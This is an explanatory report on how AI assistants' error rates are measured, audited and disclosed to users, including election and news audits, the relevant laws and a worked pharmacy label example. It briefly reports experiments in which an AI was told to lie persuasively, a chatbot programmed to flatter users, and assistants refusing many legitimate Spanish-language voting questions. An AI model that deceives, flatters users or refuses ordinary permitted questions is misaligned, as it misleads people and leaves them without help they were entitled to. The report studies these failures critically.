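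The AI in these experiments also differed from an ordinary assistant. The researchers instructed it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie, and no normal product is wrong every time. The fourth experiment, with 386 adults recruited online, was more realistic in one respect, because it compared an AI that had been right four times with one that had been right twice. With feedback, the first persuaded 90% of people and the second 55%. In the first conversation, before the AI had any record, it had persuaded 83%. Trust seems to start high and fall when people learn about mistakes, so people have little reason to stop trusting an assistant whose mistakes stay hidden.

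A deployer could check the assistant's answers and tell users its error rate, but none of these experiments tested whether knowing the error rate works as well as learning the right answer after each conversation.

Training users is another option. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. The researchers had planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, and those doctors reasoned significantly worse about the diagnoses. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. But wrong advice still impaired the doctors' reasoning after 20 hours of teaching, and a one-line warning tells users far less.

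## Audits of AI assistants and what companies and laws disclose

Most people who use an AI assistant are told about its reliability only in a one-line warning. In 2025, the line under ChatGPT's message box was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Anthropic and Google put similar lines under their assistants, Claude and Gemini, with advice to double-check. These warnings were like a medicine leaflet that says only "This medicine can have side effects." They didn't give an error rate, list the subjects where mistakes are frequent or define a mistake.

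Medical warnings have almost disappeared from AI assistants' answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, counted medical disclaimers, such as a reminder that the AI is not a doctor. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers to medical questions from 2022 models and 0.97% of answers from 2025 models. For questions about medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. Newer models make fewer medical mistakes, so some decline is reasonable. But when 99 answers in 100 have no disclaimer, users can't judge from its absence whether an answer is right.

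### Error rates in system cards

Developers measure factual errors and publish some of the results in system cards, the long technical reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, that starts on page 19. It lists only one test, of the model's performance in cases flagged by users. The card for two later models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists the same test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary for people who won't read the card, makes seven points about GPT-6 Astra, on matters such as hacking ability and resistance to misuse, but none is a factual error rate.

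Cases flagged by users come from real conversations, but they are a poor basis for estimating an overall error rate. Users flag answers they believe are wrong, so the set includes too many difficult questions and leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

A test set made of questions an old model failed can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose the old model gets a certain kind of question wrong 20% of the time, at random. If testers collect only the questions it failed and give them to an identical model, that model will fail about 20% of them, which looks like a large improvement on 100%. For a fair comparison, the testers would have to run the old model on the same questions again.

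OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, a model about a year old, had more usable figures, which Aigazine summarised. OpenAI wrote thousands of prompts to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and used an AI grader with web access to mark the answers.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

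On the medicine scale, GPT-5.2's errors would be "uncommon" if the company counted claims and "common" if it counted answers. Both rates can be right because one answer usually contains several claims. If errors were independent and answers averaged about seven claims, an error rate of 0.8% per claim would produce a rate of 5.8% per answer. A user who acts on a whole answer needs the per-answer rate.

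The size of a reported improvement also depends on which earlier model is the baseline. Aigazine reports that hallucinations dropped by 30 to 40%, which fits the 34% fall in answers with a major error compared with GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-5, against which the fall was about 21%.

Companies often advertise only the relative change in error rates. In August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol, and by its own measurement, answers with at least one factual error became about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant (van Weelie, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*). A 68% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.2%, or from 1% to 0.32%, and a user would want to check far more answers in the first case. The figure also applied only to some users, because the Sol update was for people on two paid plans, while free users got a different model,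 GPT-5.6 Luna, by default (OpenAI, 2026, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*).

The other two companies run different tests. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected organisations in April 2026, separates "factual hallucinations" from "input hallucinations" and reports tests of whether the model resists false premises. The summary's overall result is another comparison, with the model doing better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions to be answered from memory. The questions are deliberately hard, and Gemini can search the web in normal use, so the score does not show that 28% of its everyday answers are wrong.

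A user who wanted one of these figures would have to know which model was answering, find its card, and judge whether the test resembled their own question.

### Two audits of voting answers

In 2026, several outside groups tested AI assistants with questions about the US midterm elections. Voting rules suit an audit well because official answers exist, a mistake can make someone lose their vote, and people ask assistants about them. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, and most of the people who asked wanted information, such as how to register.

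The larger audit covered seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports the interim results for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which commissioned the work from the firm Dewey Digital. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October, they had collected 151,872 answers about voting rules and candidates in 63 close races.

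In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics stated a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into a mistake such as missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Across all types of questions, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error.

The overall error rate of 13.9% describes none of the products well. Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If each product supplied the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%. A voter who read "14% of AI answers about voting are wrong" would trust Claude too much and most of the others too little.

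The second audit, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), came from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026, the researchers asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions for each of ten states, in two languages, for a total of 2,400 answers. They wrote full answers from official sources beforehand, and seven analysts then marked the replies to the ordinary questions with help from an AI model. The table shows the share of those replies that were accurate, specific and complete.

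| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | under 64% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |
| All six | 71% | 55% |

Each English percentage is based on 150 answers, so the gap between Grok and Claude is three answers. The researchers asked each question once, but a model can answer differently if asked again. They warn against treating the differences as exact. The gap between the top two models and the other four is too wide for such variation to explain.

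The errors included two Muse Spark answers that put Election Day on 4 November, a day late. One in five of DeepSeek's English answers relied on information from past elections. The Spanish answers more often had the core fact right but left out exceptions and details a voter would need.

Spanish questions also went unanswered more often. In Gardner's audit, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An error rate that counted only wrong answers would miss these failures and might even make the Spanish service look safer.

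### Why the audits' rates differ

The two audits produced headline figures of 14% and 29%, but they agree better than that suggests.

| What counts as a failure | Audit | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that could mislead a voter | Gardner | 5.9% |
| An outdated or inaccurate answer, English | de la Fuente and colleagues | 12% |
| An outdated or inaccurate answer | Gardner | 13.9% |
| An outdated or inaccurate answer, Spanish | de la Fuente and colleagues | 18% |
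| Anything short of accurate and complete, English | de la Fuente and colleagues | 29% |
| Anything short of accurate and complete, Spanish | de la Fuente and colleagues | 45% |

When both audits count outdated and inaccurate answers, the rates are 12% and 13.9%. Most of the remaining difference comes from whether incomplete answers are counted, which also changed the error rate from 6% to 15% in the invented test of dose questions.

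De la Fuente and colleagues are inconsistent about how serious the incomplete answers are. They write in their summary that only the 12% had the potential to "meaningfully mislead users". But their marking guide defines an incomplete answer as one that is correct at its core and could still lead to a voter's ballot being rejected or a deadline being missed. By that definition, the whole 29% could lead to somebody losing their vote.

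Neither audit estimates how often assistants are wrong about voting in general. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits and past controversies, where models are most likely to be out of date. Error rates also depend on the kind of question. When their leading questions contained a false claim about election fraud or voting machines, no model affirmed the claim more than 4% of the time, but a model that almost never affirms such claims can still get the postal voting deadline wrong.

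Some measures can be mistaken for accuracy rates. In a test with more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 95% of the time. Anthropic concluded that users were consistently getting up-to-date information. Yet in the June audit, with web search switched on, Sonnet 4.6 gave a full and correct answer to only 64% of the English questions. The questions were different, but a model can clearly search and still get the answer wrong. Anthropic has known about this problem for years, because outside experts who tested an earlier version of Claude for the company found that it sometimes gave incorrect or outdated voting information.

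Citations are similarly limited as a guide to accuracy. The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 answers from the fall of 2025 and the following winter, and found that assistants directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. A link to the official site helps users check the answer, but it is little evidence that the answer is right, because de la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relation between the sources a model cited and its accuracy.

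### Testing through the developer interface

An audit can test something different from the product most people use. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of the six models through the developer interface, which other companies' software uses to send questions to a model. They acknowledge that this interface may lack the instructions, filters and election features that a company builds into its own app.

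Some of these features could make a large difference. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a partnership with the group Democracy Works to show voting locations and other logistics when people in the US ask ChatGPT about them. A test through the developer interface might never trigger this feature.

The June audit can't show how much the interface affected the results. A company could show this by publishing an error rate for the same questions asked in its own app.

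The developer-interface figure still applies to some people, such as residents who use a voting helper that their county built on Claude through that interface. They get whatever safeguards the county adds. The two testing methods measure different products with the same name, so each product needs its own error rate.

### Audits of news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the best-known audit of AI answers about the news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%.

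The 20% is therefore closer to a rate of wrong answers than the 45%, which people often misquote as one. The markers worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for an audience, which might have made them especially strict about attribution. An earlier round by the BBC alone, published in February 2025, found significant problems in 51% of answers, but it used fewer markers and only the BBC's material, so the 51% and the 45% don't establish a trend.

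Other figures measure narrower tasks. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a test by Columbia University's Tow Center that asked AI search tools to identify the article a quoted passage came from, which few readers need to do. Perplexity had the lowest error rate in the group, 37%.

The same article cites a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, that the top ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers to its news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard builds its prompts around circulating false claims and designs some prompts to provoke false answers, so the 35% measures how chatbots perform on hostile material.

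The apparent doubling also partly reflects a drop in refusals. The chatbots declined to answer 31% of the prompts in 2024 and none in 2025. Among the prompts they answered, the share with false claims rose from about 26% to 35%, a much smaller deterioration. Because this comparison excludes refusals, it understates the loss for users who would rather have a refusal than a false answer.

### What the law requires

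Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to state the systems' accuracy levels, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also cover foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. The Act does not set a single metric, so a provider can choose among measures as different as those in the voting audits.

High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and many that form part of a medical device. A general assistant is not high-risk just because someone asks it about a medicine dose. Even for a high-risk system, the instructions are for the deployer, such as a hospital or a bank, and these two articles do not require the deployer to pass the figure on to a patient or customer. The Act therefore requires something like the medicine summary written for doctors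 and pharmacists, but nothing like the leaflet written for patients.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date its rules for most high-risk systems would start to apply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 50 is the part of the Act that applies to ordinary chatbots. It requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and to make some kinds of AI-generated content identifiable. Blanchard and colleagues group it with disclaimers and interface labels. But Article 50 does not require companies to state how often the AI is wrong. A company can comply fully with a label that gives nearly all users information they already have, as in the British persuasion experiment.

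American guidance on medical devices comes closer to recommending a published error rate. In draft guidance from January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration recommended that the labelling of AI-enabled devices describe the model's performance and known limitations, and it offered a sample "model card" for doing so. The draft doesn't bind companies. It also applies to products that companies market as medical devices, which usually excludes general assistants, even if they answer many medical questions.

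### Liability for a wrong answer

A company that discloses nothing may still have to pay for its chatbot's mistake. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the site gave the actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused him a refund.

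In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

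Blanchard and colleagues take the case as a sign that disclosure gives organisations only limited protection. That is plausible, but the case doesn't test it directly, because Air Canada relied on correct information elsewhere on its site and not on a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes. A court could still treat a prominent warning differently. The ruling also came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts.

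Users can be responsible too. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing documents with AI-invented citations, and treated the failure as the lawyers' own. Unlike an airline passenger, a lawyer has a professional duty to check sources.

Publishing an error rate carries a legal risk. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sold hospitals an AI tool that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that its accuracy claims were probably false. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed that if it advertised such metrics, it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them. Any honest rate needs that explanation, so the settlement didn't discourage publishing one, but a cautious legal department could conclude that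 a general warning that AI "can make mistakes" is safer than any number.

### The case against a single figure

Companies also have technical reasons for not printing one error rate under the chat window. An assistant answers questions about everything from recipes to tax law, and the audits show how much the rate depends on the subject, the language and how answers are marked. Many tests switch off web search, which most products now use. Tests that mark answers only as right or wrong give a model no credit for saying it is unsure. The products also change quickly. The June audit tested GPT-5.5, and by early October OpenAI had updated GPT-5.6 Sol and released three GPT-6 models.

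These are good reasons not to publish one overall error rate, but they don't justify publishing no rates at all. Drug companies list each side effect separately instead of giving one overall rate, and an AI company could likewise give separate error rates for, say, voting rules and medicine doses. It could test the finished product with search switched on and list each rate with a date and model name. OpenAI must have measured both models' error rates to calculate its 68% improvement, so it could have published those too.

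Published error rates can help people choose where to look for an answer. A voter who knew that one assistant got voting rules wrong in a third of its answers and another in a tenth could choose the second, or go straight to the state's election website. A more basic objection is that the rate makes no practical difference, because users should check anything important if an assistant is wrong more than about 1% of the time, whether the rate is 3% or 30%. This is sound advice for a medicine dose, but for most other questions people have limited time and check only some answers.

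## Calculating and testing an error-rate label for an AI assistant

Users need error rates for the kinds of question they ask so that they can decide which answers to check. An invented example shows how a deployer could calculate them. A pharmacy chain offers its customers an AI assistant and hires an auditor to test it. The auditor randomly selects 500 questions that customers have asked and enters them into the finished product. A pharmacist then marks each answer, counting it as wrong if it contains a false statement that could change what a customer does. The pharmacist finds 20 wrong answers, an error rate of 4 in 100.

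### The margin of error

Another 500 questions would probably give a slightly different count, so the true rate may not be exactly 4%. The Wilson interval is a type of confidence interval that works well for small percentages. It uses the share of wrong answers (p), the number of answers (n) and a constant, z, which is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.04 and n = 500, the interval runs from 2.6% to 6.1%. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 2.3% to 5.7%, but it fails when errors are very rare. If the pharmacist had found no errors, it would give a range of 0% to 0%, even though an assistant that sometimes makes errors could still get 500 answers right.

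The whole Wilson interval lies within the European band for "common", so the verbal descriptor is clear even though the exact rate isn't.

The interval accounts only for random variation in which questions the auditor drew. If the pharmacist missed one wrong answer in five, the assistant really made 25 errors and its error rate was 5%. If the auditor had made up the questions, the result might not apply to customers' questions.

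If errors are independent, a customer who asks ten questions has about a 34% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.96¹⁰). The chance would be 23% at the low end of the interval and 47% at the high end.

### Claims of very low error rates

The pharmacy might prefer to advertise that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers are wrong. It can estimate how much testing that would take with the rule of three, which drug companies apply to side effects that never appeared in their trials. If n tested answers contain no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about 3/n. If an audit of 500 answers found no errors, the pharmacy could claim "fewer than 1 in 167". It would need about 3,000 answers without an error to claim fewer than 1 in 1,000.

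One error among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1 in 630. The auditor would have to mark about 4,750 answers in total, without finding another error, to support the claim. An assistant for which the claim is true will still often fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of answering 3,000 questions without an error.

Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. It would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support that figure by direct counting.

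### Rates by task and severity

The auditor also sorts the questions by subject and asks the pharmacist which errors could have seriously harmed someone.

| Kind of question | Answers | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval | Could cause serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing and taking medicines | 250 | 3 | 1.2% | 0.4 to 3.5% | 0 |
| Side effects | 150 | 5 | 3.3% | 1.4 to 7.6% | 1 |
| Adult doses | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 2.6 to 15.9% | 1 |
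| Children's doses | 40 | 8 | 20% | 10.5 to 34.8% | 4 |
| All | 500 | 20 | 4% | 2.6 to 6.1% | 6 |

Children's doses account for 8% of the questions, 40% of the errors and two thirds of the dangerous errors. The average of 4% does not show this because most customers ask about safer subjects. Someone who asks ten questions about children's doses has an 89% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, compared with 11% for ten questions about storing and taking medicines.

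Splitting the results makes each rate less certain. With only 40 answers about children's doses, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 3. The auditor could test 400 such questions instead, which would narrow the range to between 16% and 24% if the measured rate stayed at 20%.

The auditor should also choose the categories before seeing the results. Suppose the true error rate is 4% for every subject, and the auditor splits the 500 questions into 20 groups of 25. Luck alone gives a 28% chance that at least one group will have four or more errors, which is a rate of at least 16%.

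An answer can be right by the auditor's standard and still be dangerous. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (Humpherys and Jones, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a patient with chest pain. An AI tool names acid reflux as the most likely cause, with a probability of 52%. But there is also a 30% chance of a heart problem, a blood clot in the lung or a tear in the main artery. About 56 in 1,000 such patients would die or have a cardiac arrest within 30 days, compared with one in 1,000 patients who really have reflux. A tester who checked only whether the tool had named the most likely cause would mark "reflux" as correct. For questions about symptoms, leaving out a serious possibility therefore has to count as an error.

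### Four ways to write the result

The pharmacy could express the overall result in any of the formats that medicine researchers have tested.

| Format | What users would see |
|---|---|
| Verbal descriptor | Wrong answers are common. |
| Number | 4 in 100 answers were wrong. |
| Combined format | Wrong answers are common (4 in 100 answers). |
| Icon array | A grid of 100 squares, 4 dark and 96 white, with the caption "Each dark square is a wrong answer" |

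The words are even less useful for the separate rates. On the European scale, errors would be "common" for storing and taking medicines, side effects and adult doses, although the rates range from 1.2% to 6.7%. For children's doses they would be "very common", which readers interpret almost the same way as "common". A customer who saw only the words could think all four subjects were about equally risky.

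The trials of leaflet wording favour numbers without the words, and a constant denominator makes the rates easier to compare. A label based on this evidence could read:

> In November 2026, we tested this assistant on 500 questions from customers. A pharmacist marked the answers.  
> **Children's doses:** 20 in 100 answers were wrong. Half of these mistakes could have seriously harmed a child. Always check the dose in the leaflet or ask a pharmacist.  
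> **Adult doses:** 7 in 100 answers were wrong. Check the dose in the leaflet.  
> **Side effects:** 3 in 100 answers were wrong.  
> **Storing and taking medicines:** 1 in 100 answers was wrong.

"20 in 100" makes the test of children's doses look larger than it was. "8 of the 40 answers we tested" would show the test's actual size but be harder to compare with the other lines. The pharmacy could keep "20 in 100" on the label and put the counts, intervals, model version and definition of an error on a linked page.

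### Where the comparison with medicines holds and fails

An AI error rate, like a medicine's side-effect rate, depends on the group of cases used to calculate it. Readers are also likely to overestimate the frequency meant by "common" on either kind of label.

Unlike a drug, which stays the same after its trials, an assistant can change overnight if the deployer replaces its model. The old error rate may then be wrong, and a small audit could easily miss the change. An auditor would need to check about 1,900 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 6%.

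The overall error rate can change when people ask different questions, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the pharmacy puts the same assistant on a website for parents, where half the questions are about children's doses, 20% about adult doses, 20% about side effects and 10% about storing and taking medicines. The overall error rate would rise from 4% to about 12%. Humpherys and Jones describe a similar effect with a hypothetical program that reads breast scans. If suspicious scans make up 40% of cases at a new clinic instead of 10%, the risk of cancer for a patient with the same output rises from 2.5% to 4.6%. The error rates for each subject change less, as long as the questions within each subject stay similar.

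Users can also check an answer before acting on it, whereas patients can't check in advance whether a drug will give them a headache. Separate error rates are therefore more useful than a list of side effects in one respect, because they show users where checking is worth the time. If each check takes two minutes, a customer would need about 10 minutes on average to find a wrong children's dose, and almost three hours to find an error about storing or taking medicines.

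Some answers are much harder to check than others. A parent can compare a dose with the leaflet, but few people can tell whether an explanation of their chest pain is right. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* that people looking for health information may instead have to decide whether to ask an AI at all.

The biggest difference is that leaflet readers tend to expect too much harm, while users of AI assistants often accept wrong answers. An alarming word can therefore discourage leaflet readers from taking a medicine they need. The same word might make AI users suitably more cautious, but it could also make them reject right answers.

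Zhou and colleagues tested stronger warnings with 500 US adults. A control group of 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" in a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each with a type of risk, an example of a bad health answer and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Everyone then read the same five health conversations with ChatGPT.

| Average on a five-point scale | "AI can make mistakes" | Risk cards |
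|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use it | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The cards clearly reduced trust, and cards about health risks reduced it more than cards about general risks. Trust fell most among people who knew less about AI, who had trusted it more without the cards. But the cards did not make people more confident about when to use an assistant, and the small difference in confidence in the table could be due to chance.

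This shows that a stronger warning can reduce trust where it is probably too high. It doesn't show that people relied on better answers afterwards, because the participants never had to accept or reject one. The cards also described types of risk instead of giving error rates. A deployer that exaggerated an assistant's error rate to get the same effect would mislead users, and those who noticed that most answers were right would probably stop believing the label.

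### Existing proposals for AI labels

The best-known proposal is the "Model Facts" label, a one-page summary for doctors and nurses who use an AI model's predictions. In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) describe the problem that led to the label. Their team at Duke University had built a model to predict which patients would die in hospital, so that doctors could discuss care with them early. Somebody then asked whether the model could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

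The team remembered an earlier model that had rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without asthma. Hospitals had been sending the patients with asthma to intensive care, and the extra treatment had kept many of them alive. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed less treatment could have put these patients in danger.

The Model Facts label states what the model is for and when not to use it. The example label, for a model that predicts sepsis, warns staff not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. The label also gives the model's version, location and measured performance. Sendak and colleagues want hospitals to produce a new label for each new setting and to update it over time. This approach also suits AI assistants, because the models and the questions people ask them change.

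The performance section is less suitable for the public. It includes AUROC, although the same article calls this "a measure that provides no actionable guidance" for a clinician who receives an alert. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* says the design also left out patients' perspectives. *Accelerating health system innovation* reports that Duke's innovation institute now produces these labels for its own machine-learning projects. However, Sendak and colleagues wrote that the format still needed rigorous testing.

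In *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology* (August 2026), Moon, Tamura and colleagues from the American Psychiatric Association propose a label for mental health apps that use AI. They criticise the Duke label and a similar one as too technical for typical clinicians and patients. Their label has eight sections, including warnings about using the app in a crisis. The main text should be at the reading level of an American sixth-grader (aged about 11 or 12), with technical details available separately.

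The new label has a field for "the model's performance across studies" but doesn't define an error or specify how to count errors. Two companies could therefore fill in the same field with figures that users can't compare. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not want to publish unfavourable information, and that nobody has formally tested the label yet.

Patients seem to want labels of some kind. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 33 participants (78.6%) said labels would be necessary for AI tools used in their care, although some feared that labels would confuse people or oversimplify.

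In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) tested what such a label should contain. They asked 340 US patients to choose between pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. High accuracy, regulatory approval, oversight by a doctor and an advantage over usual care each made patients 14 to 19% more likely to trust the app.

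Patients were right to prefer the more accurate device, but approval and oversight increased trust by similar amounts, even though neither shows how often the device is wrong. A company could therefore gain trust by mentioning approval and leaving out the error rate. Zhu and colleagues measured trust and willingness to use the device, so their experiments can't show whether any label helped patients spot a false alarm.

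### How companies test medicine leaflets

Companies have a well-established way to test whether people can use a medicine leaflet. The European Commission's readability guideline describes one version. An interviewer gives the printed leaflet to people who might need the medicine and asks them 12 to 15 questions in random order, worded differently from the leaflet. Participants have to find the information, explain it in their own words and describe what they would do. The company tests the leaflet on ten people, revises it if necessary, and repeats this with new people until the results are good enough. It then tests the final version on another ten.

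A leaflet passes if at least 16 of the 20 people answer each question correctly. In *User test*, Sherwood, an assessor at Sweden's medicines agency, explains that at least 90% of people should find the information and 90% of those should understand it, which is 81% of the total. The company can't average results across questions, so 20 correct answers about storage don't make up for only 12 about an overdose.

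The test is good at finding problems but poor at measuring how many people understand. If 16 of 20 people answer correctly, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 58% to 92%. A question that only 70% of readers could answer correctly would still pass about a quarter of the time.

In *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public*, Raynor and Bryant (2013) used the method on a summary of how regulators had assessed a cancer medicine. They tested 19 points with four groups of ten people. Only 6 reached the target in the original, both on paper and on screen. After revision, 14 did on paper and 16 on screen.

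One of the questions was how many people taking the tablets got an inflamed food pipe. The original wording was "seen in between 1 and 10 patients in a hundred". All ten readers found the statement, but only five understood it. The revised wording was "affects less than 1 in 10 people", and nine of ten understood it. Raynor and Bryant had also moved the statement into a bulleted list, which may explain some of the improvement.

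Finding information in a leaflet can be harder than understanding it. Yang and colleagues cite a study of three leaflets in which readers found only 75% of the topics but understood about 90% of what they found. Users could miss an AI label even more often. If 30% of users notice the label and 90% of those understand it, only 27% of all users both see and understand it.

### The naloxone label

A much larger test shows why a label can do well on each instruction and still fail as a whole. The FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study* tested a label for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. The agency wanted people to be able to buy and use the drug without help from a doctor or pharmacist. Before the main test, its researchers revised the label after interviewing 36 people and tried out the questions on another 36 (Oakes, 2020, *FDA labeling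 study helps clear path for OTC naloxone*).

In the main test, 710 people read the label and described what they would do if a friend overdosed. The researchers set a target for each instruction in advance. The whole 95% interval had to be at or above the target, which is stricter than requiring the average to reach it.

| What people had to describe | Share correct | 95% interval | Target | Result |
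|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for an overdose | 95.8% | 94.0 to 97.1% | 85% | met |
| Give the first dose | 98.2% | 96.9 to 99.0% | 85% | met |
| Call 911 immediately | 90.3% | 87.9 to 92.4% | 90% | missed |
| All three steps | 81.1% | 78.0 to 83.9% | 85% | missed |

Most people could describe each step, but nearly one in five got the sequence wrong. Small failures add up when a task has several steps. The sequence also seems to have been scored more strictly than the separate steps. Failures on the separate steps could account for at most 112 people, but 134 failed the sequence. Some of them described giving the drug before checking the person, so the order probably explains part of the difference.

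The average also combines groups of readers with very different results. Among people with normal literacy, 87.9% got the sequence right, compared with 67.5% of those with low literacy.

The FDA still judged the label acceptable. Its reviewers noted that the researchers had marked the answers strictly, and that some people who failed the 911 step mentioned calling 911 in other answers. They also recommended that companies try to improve the wording of that step. Accepting the label seems reasonable for a drug that can save lives, but it shows that a label can miss a target and still be used.

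Yang and colleagues recommend that regulators choose "must-pass" messages in advance and require every important group of readers to reach the target. For the pharmacy's assistant, an obvious must-pass message would be to check every children's dose. If the pharmacy tested the label on 200 people and wanted the whole Wilson interval to be at or above 80%, at least 172 would have to understand this message correctly.

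### Testing the AI label on decisions

People who understand a label may not follow it. The review *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* reports that at least 90% of people often understand individual statements on a drug label. But people may do worse when they combine several statements to decide whether a medicine is suitable for them, or when they use the medicine.

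AI warnings can have the same weakness. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used a chatbot programmed to approve of whatever they had done. Some saw a banner stating that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The labels changed people's opinion of the chatbot but did not reduce its influence on them, so a survey of opinions would have made the labels look more effective than they were.

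The pharmacy should therefore measure how often customers rely on right and wrong answers. It could randomly assign people to different labels, give them realistic questions and answers, and let them look things up before deciding what to do. With an error rate of 4%, each person should see 24 right answers and one wrong one. If half the answers were wrong, as in some experiments on AI advice, a label saying "4 in 100" would be false in the test. Across all participants, two in five of the wrong answers should be about children's doses, to match the audit.

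The test needs many people because each person sees only one wrong answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 60% to 50%, the test would need about 390 people per group. The table shows invented results for three labels, with 400 people in each group.

| Label | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| "AI can make mistakes" | 240 of 400 (60%) | 8,640 of 9,600 (90%) |
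| "Wrong answers are common" | 180 of 400 (45%) | 6,720 of 9,600 (70%) |
| Separate error rates | 180 of 400 (45%) | 8,448 of 9,600 (88%) |

Compared with the general warning, each of the other two labels stops people from accepting 60 wrong answers. But "Wrong answers are common" also makes them reject 1,920 more right answers, or 32 for every wrong answer avoided. The label with separate rates makes them reject 192 more, or about three for every wrong answer avoided. A test that measured only overreliance would have rated the two labels equally.

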